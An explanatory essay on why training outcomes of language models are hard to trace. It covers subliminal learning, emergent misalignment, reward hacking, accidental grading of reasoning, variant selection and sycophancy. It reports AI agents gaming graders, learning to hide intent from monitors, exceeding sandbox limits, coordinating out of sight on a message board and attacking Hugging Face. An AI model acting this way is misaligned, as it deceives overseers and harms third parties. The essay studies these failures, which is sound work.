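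They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the number lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more powerful classifier might do better. But the preference didn't seem to be tied to any particular number, so counting how often each number appears wouldn't have helped an overseer detect it.

The effect is fragile, so it is uncertain how much it matters for real training. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, it varied a lot between traits, some animals became less popular after training on "their" numbers, and one of the three models, Ministral, showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on models that handle images, in which the strength of the effect also depended on the trait and the model.

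Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a more basic limit in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, with the "rank" controlling how many. Transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the context. One student trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% it started with. But some animals that barely transferred at rank 8 transferred well at rank 64. Van der Weijden and colleagues used only rank 8, so Ministral may be more susceptible than their results suggest.

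Teacher and student also seem to need the same starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Olmo and Qwen models, and none transferred. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters, and its synthetic text often comes from a different family of models, so this kind of subliminal learning is probably a small risk there. The risk is more plausible in post-training, where developers often fine-tune a model on its own outputs or those of a closely related model.

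Another kind of transfer doesn't need a shared starting model. Draganov and colleagues found that a dataset of short, concise answers can carry a bias from one model family to another, and that none of the defences they tried could reliably detect it in the data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) discusses this work and looks for such biases using only the text. Here the meaning of the words does seem to carry the bias, so better text analysis may eventually find it. Because models now write so much pretraining data, this kind of transfer looks like the more serious problem.

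Knowing the teacher's preferences may not be enough either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that expressed it in different ways. What the students picked up depended on the wording of those documents as well as on how strongly the teacher showed the preference. An auditor of the student's data might therefore need to see the teacher's training data too.

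### Narrow data with broad effects

A reader can also understand every example in a dataset and still not foresee how training on it will change the model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then produced answers unrelated to code that expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

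A programmer reviewing the training data could have spotted the security holes, but the data didn't contain any threats or plans for world domination. Other narrow datasets can also make a model misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%.

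The biggest replication is more reassuring. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also trained matching versions on secure code, to separate the effect of the security holes from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

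GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on its best-known questions, which its researchers had picked after seeing the answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of data, since Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which bad medical and security advice had a stronger effect than insecure code. Some also comes from measurement, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers, and that the usual tests don't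 separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think training strengthens a villainous persona already in the model, while others point to the intent implied by the data or to the training process.

Filtering the pretraining data may not prevent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that compared four versions of the pretraining data. Models from all four versions became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

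Stopping training early often prevents misalignment. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 steps, or about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment. It did show significant misalignment by the end of the run, 35 steps later. The later examples were of the same kind as the earlier ones, so a reviewer who had read all 5,400 could not have told from the text when the misalignment would appear.

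Even the length of training examples can matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a handful of well-behaved examples could undo emergent misalignment almost immediately, then traced most of this effect to differences in response length. After the lengths were evened out without changing the meaning, repeated rounds of training could make the models misaligned and aligned again.

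## Reinforcement learning: environments nobody has fully read and faults found late

A pretraining corpus is fixed before the run starts, so developers can search it and delete text from it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces most of its training data during the run. What it writes in an episode depends on its parameters at that moment, so nobody can read the episodes in advance, and the model has normally trained on them by the time anyone does. Running the same environments again would give different episodes.

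Reading an environment in advance only partly tells developers what a model will do there. A weak model may never find a flaw in the grader, while a stronger one, or the same one after another week of training, may find it and exploit it thousands of times. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company checks environments before training and has fixed many faults this way, but the model still trained on some bad environments.

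Frontier developers treat the scale of their RL as a trade secret, so public figures are patchy. OpenAI used AI to review "millions of model rollouts", its term for episodes, while investigating a security incident in 2026. At ten minutes per episode, one person working full time would need 83 years to read a million of them, and many episodes would take far longer than ten minutes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* includes a guess that one OpenAI model's training run came to ten trillion tokens. Reading that many tokens would take 250,000 person-years at the speed assumed earlier for pretraining data.

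### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from about a decade ago in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a trick for passing the grader more common once the model finds it. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a coding task. It fails in 63, and in one it finds a trick that makes the grader record a pass. A common method subtracts the group's average score, here 1/64 or about 0.016, from each attempt's score. The trick gets 0.984 and each honest failure gets −0.016, so the update makes the trick more likely and the honest approaches slightly less likely. If five of the next 64 attempts use the trick, the model has five examples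 to learn from, whereas training on a bad document doesn't add more copies of it to a pretraining corpus.

The danger is greatest when a task is broken or too hard, because then no honest attempt earns a reward. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks, but says unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the size of its runs make it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

Graders also go wrong in different ways. A program that runs tests may check only part of the task, and a model that scores answers may accept a wrong one because it sounds confident. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a set of realistic examples, the monitor caught about 90% of them but failed to reliably detect some kinds, including hacks that exploit these two faults. Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a hack, because good programmers look for shortcuts too. OpenAI admits that the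 boundary is difficult to draw during training.

Even when staff see reward hacking in transcripts, they may not know what it will lead to. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed hacks that loosely resembled the model's later misbehaviour, such as working around restrictions that blocked a task. Staff couldn't tell how these hacks would carry over to real use, and Anthropic says it didn't know the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. It thinks the later behaviour came mostly from the model generalising badly, and only partly from rewards for similar actions.

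### How OpenAI's models came to like goblins

A fault in a grader can also be a slight preference that nobody knew was there. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

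A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and staff found that it was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". To find out whether training was also responsible, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from the RL runs that did the same task with and without these words. They checked how each reward signal had scored the outputs. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, when about half would be expected if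 the words made no difference to the score.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in responses with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. The model's outputs then became examples for later fine-tuning, which probably strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

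OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex.

OpenAI doesn't report training a model with the reward removed and everything else unchanged, so the explanation relies on correlations, though they are strong and consistent with each other. The fault lasted for several months and affected several models because no benchmark score fell, no training metric spiked, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless.

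The investigation was also easier than most will be, because once somebody suspected goblins, staff could search every output and dataset for the word and count how often it appeared. They would have no obvious word to search for if a model had become slightly more evasive.

### Reasoning that graders weren't supposed to see

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have other models read it, for signs of cheating. This works much better if the reasoning has no effect on the reward. Suppose a model cheats in two attempts but mentions the plan in its reasoning in only one. A grader that sees the reasoning will mark down the attempt that mentions the plan and give the other full marks, which trains the model to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes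 experiments in which penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent.

Anthropic had a policy against training on reasoning. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing the model and its safety tests, to clarify that it had followed this policy (Anthropic, 2025). The next version, Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. In the main text of that model's sabotage risk report, Anthropic stated that it didn't train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way.

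Two months later, Anthropic disclosed in its risk update on Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of RL episodes, and in some cases to preference models, which score answers by what people are likely to prefer. The error affected tasks performed through a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

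Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier, separate error that Anthropic disclosed in Opus 4.6's system card. It exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had found this error but had not yet noticed a much larger one of the same kind in the same model. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, though the company seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid this.

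In describing the larger error, Anthropic gives no dates and doesn't explain how staff discovered it. The error lasted long enough to affect at least three models. It could stay hidden because a grader that receives too much text still returns a score, and training continues as normal. Anthropic's check before training looked for reward hacks and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, so an environment could pass both tests and still send the wrong text to its grader.

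Redwood Research suspects that many groups were writing environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure all of them kept the model's reasoning out of the grader's input. It labels this as speculation, but the error was confined to three areas, which is consistent with that explanation. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the error, if the person inspecting them knew that reasoning shouldn't be there. Software can also test for the error without anyone reading transcripts, by changing only the reasoning in a transcript and checking whether the reward changes.

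Nobody knows how much harm the error did. Anthropic thinks it may have affected how well Mythos Preview can keep secrets or reason without showing its reasoning. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also much more capable overall, so the increase may have nothing to do with the error. To find out, Anthropic would have to train the model again without the error.

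Anthropic doesn't regard the errors it found during the model's development as a significant safety risk for a model of this ability, but says the same rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable ones. It already had little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning gives a complete picture. Redwood Research accepts that Anthropic's safety argument doesn't depend much on the reasoning and praises the company for disclosing the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thinks Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but guesses that these errors aren't the main reason. Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to score, and the habits they learn there could carry over to the reasoning.

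That makes the accident seem fairly minor. Redwood mostly criticizes the company procedures that allowed it to happen. Anthropic unknowingly broke its own publicly stated rule for at least two model releases. An outsider who relied on the sabotage risk report in February would have misunderstood how Opus 4.6 was trained, and the people who wrote the report apparently misunderstood it too.

### Small shares of very large runs

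OpenAI made a similar mistake. It built a system to detect training on reasoning, scanned its past runs and found that some graders had received the reasoning of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI concluded that this probably hadn't done much damage and showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publishing them.

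OpenAI's evidence was mainly that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a measure of how useful the reasoning is to a monitor stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For a smaller case, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found no effect on this measure. It didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have added. The remaining concern is about the size of the run.

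Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning referred to a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowered the reward in those episodes and nowhere else. The share of all episodes with a lowered reward would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a slip.) No average over the run would show this. But those few episodes would all push the model in the same direction, away from mentioning such a wish, and the other episodes might not push back. By the end the model could have stopped mentioning it, with the rest of its reasoning unchanged and its monitoring score as good as before.

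The grader might also respond to reasoning everywhere, but too weakly for OpenAI to notice. To test for an effect, OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two versions of the second kind with slightly different instructions. Such versions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, Redwood's reviewer suggests, so the comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of scores. If the run came to ten trillion tokens, the number of tokens affected could be as high as

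1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion

Whether that is enough to matter depends on how weak pressure adds up over many episodes. Redwood's reviewer assumes it adds up linearly. Under that assumption, if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in the reward, 10 million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 1,000 episodes in which it alone determined the reward. Simple theory predicts this when learning rates are small, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it. Frontier companies probably know much more about this than outsiders.

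On this assumption, a tiny share of a frontier run can still be a large amount of training. Redwood Research finds it plausible that the affected part of OpenAI's run, even scaled down this way, used more RL than almost any published research on how quickly training makes reasoning less trustworthy. If so, academic experiments that found no damage would be weak evidence about OpenAI's run. OpenAI could check the comparison but hasn't published how much RL it does.

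The argument has weak points. Because of the slip, the review overstates the affected share in the first scenario by a factor of ten, although the second scenario still gives the higher figure. OpenAI also ran its own experiments on the effects of grading reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tracked, such as how confident it sounded, didn't change substantially, which Redwood's reviewer finds compelling for those properties. But a rare behaviour, such as an occasional mention of bad motives, might disappear faster, and OpenAI's experiments didn't test for that.

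So the argument gives no strong reason to think the models were damaged. The reviewer puts the chance that they learned to suppress signs of power-seeking goals or anything else concerning at perhaps 3%. But the argument does give reason to doubt that 1.5% of episodes is too few to worry about. Souly and colleagues found something comparable in pretraining, where 250 planted documents had about the same effect in a large corpus as in a small one. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment for RL at frontier scale.

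Preventing this kind of error may not be enough to keep reasoning trustworthy. Companies sometimes fine-tune new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on flaws in the older models' reasoning. The reviewer thinks this could easily matter more than the accidental grading.

### Agents that left notes for one another

In May and June 2026, OpenAI ran RL on several research models that it didn't plan to release. In many of the environments, agents were meant to work alone and without internet access.

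On May 8, one agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. On May 12, an agent in a different run needed a missing file and left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also gained access to the internet.

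OpenAI's staff came across the problem several times before they understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the main occasions. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the board. They linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

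On July 4, agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down. Security staff found signs of a serious compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't realise the board existed or how significant it was. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had set up a new board by the next day.

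Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, and on July 20, ten weeks after the first note, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

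The best figures for the scale of this activity come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a Redwood researcher to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR investigated only these July evaluations, not the training runs in May and June where the behaviour first appeared.

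After the attack, OpenAI searched its old training transcripts for similar behavior. In one run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they weren't supposed to touch, and some earned rewards afterward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, using an interface that couldn't set the time. It went outside the interface to set it and was also rewarded.

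The message boards may have a similar origin. In some environments, OpenAI trains agents to work together using a provided tool, and it believes the habit spread to environments without the tool. Over the same training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed fairly flat and would have given little cause for concern on its own.

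This is good evidence that training rewarded some of the conduct seen in July. It's weaker evidence that those rewards caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that they may have contributed. The company doesn't report rerunning the training without the faulty environments. It also improved its monitors using what it had learned from the attack, so the rates measure what OpenAI can find with hindsight.

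The evaluation itself was part of the cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part.

OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning in many of its frontier RL runs, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff had already received warnings in May, June and July. The separate observations didn't reach anyone who put them together and had reason to stop the work.

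The harm here was much greater than in the other two cases, and OpenAI's response was much stronger. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the attack and partly because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL that involves both tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the attack. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

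OpenAI is also introducing more graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. They reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the problem with the spreadsheet task, since an agent could then earn a reward without the missing files. But the new graders can have faults too. For example, if one rewards agents for wrongly claiming that a task is broken, a model could learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

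## How the number of variants obscures why a model turned out as it did

Developers usually test a new grader, dataset or setting by training one version of a model with it and another without. They do this so often that a released model has been selected through a long series of trials. To explain how it turned out, an outsider would need to know what the developers tried, what they measured and how much of each result was luck.

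### Where variants come from

Most variants are small trial runs. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations while building SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, according to the company's guide, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). "Ablation" originally meant removing a component to see what it contributed, but developers now use the word for almost any test of a single change. A typical small test in the guide trains a 1-billion-parameter model for a day and a half on eight GPUs. Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, 58% as many as the main pretraining run.

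Larger developers seem to spend an even bigger share on work other than the final run. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research computing at OpenAI in 2024 and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

In a settings sweep, developers train the same model many times with different values of a setting such as the learning rate. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection did this on small models and fitted a formula to predict good values for training Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. Researchers also repeat a recipe with a new random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. *DataDecide* (2025) describes 1,050 models made from 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, with three seeds each.

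Some variants are merged into the released model. Ettinger and colleagues ordered the data differently in two parallel runs for the larger Olmo 3, then averaged the resulting parameters. If a parameter is 2.8 in one run and 3.2 in the other, it is 3.0 in the merged model. No gradient step produced the merged model, and each run's log covers the training of a model that wasn't released.

Merging and choosing among runs also make the records easier to get wrong. For the smallest model in OLMo 2, the previous generation, the developers picked one of several parallel runs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the published model doesn't match the last saved checkpoint of the run it supposedly came from.

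### Picking a winner from noisy scores

Suppose a team trains 100 equally good variants, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will be about 2.5 points above the average. With 10 variants the expected lead is about 1.5 points, and with 1,000 about 3.2. If the team retrains the winner with a new seed, the lead should disappear on average, but someone may already have recorded an explanation for it.

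Usually the variants do differ a little. If their true quality has a standard deviation of *s* and the noise has a standard deviation of *n*, and both follow a bell curve, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is

*s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

With *s* = 0.5 and *n* = 1, this is 20%. The best of 100 variants would lead the average by about 2.8 points, of which less than 0.6 would be real.

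Noise of this size is realistic. For some recipes in *DataDecide*, the standard deviation in accuracy across repeated runs of a billion-parameter model reached 2 percentage points.

The best-known dispute about this effect concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and models are scored and ranked by those votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

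The site first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this reply skips the main point, which is that a company can submit dozens of models and release whichever scores highest.

It's less clear how much a company gains this way. Singh and colleagues simulate a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 for 20, which can't both be right for the same spread of scores. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect fades as people vote on the released model. It also says any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for. If a provider tests more than 10 in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the winner's score as provisional until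 the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly responds that the gap is within the margin of error, but someone can exploit that margin by submitting several copies and keeping the best. The margins were around 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points from luck on average. LMArena's smaller estimate may assume more votes per model.

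LMArena also argues that helping providers find their best model is good. It often is good for quality, but it also changes which traits reach the public. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often end up with several candidates that are good at different things, and that a clear leaderboard lead can decide between them. If voters like flattery, their favourite of 27 variants will tend to be a more flattering one. Someone who examined only the winner's data and graders wouldn't learn that the votes had favoured this trait.

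### Changes that behave differently together

Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, adding each successful change to the baseline, and testing the next change against that. This is sensible, but it means the team tests each change only alongside the ones it accepted earlier. A change that failed in the first month might have worked with something the team added in the third, and the old test result wouldn't show that.

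Twenty optional changes can be paired in 190 ways and combined in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. If each run used as much computing as one of Hugging Face's small tests, running every pair once would take about 55,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of SmolLM3's main run, and running every combination would take as much computing as nearly 1,100 main runs.

So a well-funded team could test all the pairs once, but one run per pair wouldn't reveal much. Measuring an interaction takes four scores:

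interaction = both changes − A alone − B alone + neither

Suppose changes A and B each add half a point alone, but the model with both is 2 points worse than the baseline. The interaction is −2 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −3. If each of the four scores has independent noise of 1 point, the interaction has noise of 2 points, so even an interaction this large would be hard to tell from luck.

Reflection instead periodically bundled many proposed changes, trained a larger model with all of them, and checked whether the result matched the forecast. This tests the combination the team wants to use in a single run. If the bundle falls short, the team still has to find out which changes are responsible. A bundle can also match the loss forecast while changing the model's behaviour in a way nobody measured.

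### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, its model in ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. The update it examines included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

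Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes adds 1.2 points to the flattering reply. The honest reply leads by 1.8 points with one change and by 0.6 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.6 points and training starts to favour it. A team that had tested each change alone and in every pair would have seen the honest reply score higher every time.

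OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Results on its standard evaluations were generally good, but none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

That gap also weakens the explanation. If nobody measured sycophancy in the separate versions, one of them may already have been sycophantic. The version with the thumbs-up signal is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. To tell whether a single change or the combination caused the sycophancy, staff would have to measure it in versions that each had only one of the changes. OpenAI may well have had those versions, because it had tested the changes independently, but it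 reports no such comparison.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over such problems. These changes should catch another sycophantic update, but they won't help much with a trait that nobody has thought to measure.

### Models that descend from other models

A variant's history begins before its own training run. Most fine-tuned models inherit the parameters of an earlier model, and many also learn from text that other models wrote. In one small example, the reward that first encouraged GPT-5.5's goblins dated from earlier models.

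Some developers now create this kind of inheritance deliberately. Reflection trained separate specialists, including one for agent tasks and one for safety, and then trained the final Beam model to match them. A behavior in Beam could therefore come from a grader that scored one of the specialists.

Fine-tuned models can also inherit security weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that attack prompts designed against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models. The paper tries to work out which models descend from which without relying on developers' reports, because sharing sites don't require developers to name a model's parent and nobody verifies what they report.

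Finding a model's family is easier than finding its parent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared the single-token answers of 163 models and assigned each to the family of its closest match. The assignment was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. For this reason, *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats the direction of descent as a separate problem.

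Ogawa and colleagues rely on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make model B. B should give higher probabilities than the base model to both sets of examples, while A should do so only for the mathematics examples. Going from A to B therefore adds one skill, which suggests that A is the parent. Their method scores every possible parent this way and finds the tree with the highest total score.

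One method tries to identify which model another was derived from. In tests on 25 trees of seven or nine models, it identified the correct parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% of the time with only similar examples. Guessing that every model came straight from the root would be right 32% of the time. With access to all the parameters, a simple comparison of distances between models recovered every link, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

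These conditions are much easier than those of a real investigation. The researchers had every model in the tree and knew the root and all the fine-tuning tasks. In a real investigation, the variants a developer discarded are usually missing. The method also doesn't cover merged models, or models linked only because one trained on the other's outputs, which is how the goblins seem to have reached GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Real trees are also deeper. The 455 public models in the benchmark from *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) have at most three generations of ancestors, whereas the ancestry of Olmo 3 Instruct is up to eight layers deep.

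### When comparing variants does reveal causes

Variants are also the best way to find out why a model turned out as it did. If two runs differ in only one part of their setup, and their results differ by more than a change of seed would explain, the difference in setup is very probably the cause. Without such comparisons, an investigator has only correlations. A company that trains hundreds of variants should in principle understand its recipe better than one that trains a single model.

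Comparing two recipes works well when the effect is large and the team repeats the runs. Small effects require many more runs. If results have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the difference between two recipes with three runs each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. For a 1-point difference to equal two standard errors, the team would need 32 runs of each recipe.

Reflection, for example, tested every proposed pretraining change on a series of increasingly large models and calculated how much more or less computation the old recipe would need to reach the same loss. It treated differences within 5% as noise. This is a reasonable way to avoid mistaking noise for a real effect, but small effects can compound. Twenty changes that each gave a true gain of 3% would together give a gain of 81% (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81), yet each would look like noise in its own test. Small harmful effects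 could accumulate the same way.

Even a careful comparison can include an unintended difference. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added documents to the training data of a small OLMo 2 model and used the original developers' run as the control. The researchers used a different training setup from the developers, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the change they saw on documents they hadn't added. The biggest change was in the subject area that received most of the added text, which suggests that the data was responsible.

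A result from a small model also has to hold at the size of the final model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version did better at one learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one. They attribute this to two effects of a gradient step, a direct benefit that grows with the learning rate and a side effect that grows with its square. Suppose one dataset improves the model by 3*r* − 4*r*² at learning rate *r*, and another by 2*r* − *r*². The first dataset gives the larger improvement at *r* = 0.1 (0.26 against 0.19), but the second does at *r* = 0.5 (0.75 against 0.50).

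Wang and colleagues write that one team at a company often picks the data using small models with fixed settings, and another team then tunes the settings for the big run. The data team's reasons for its choice may no longer apply after that tuning. They found that training the small models with a tiny learning rate largely fixes this. Across 23 data recipes, the ranking on a small model then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking on a larger, tuned one. However, the larger model had only a billion parameters, and the recipes were ranked by average loss.

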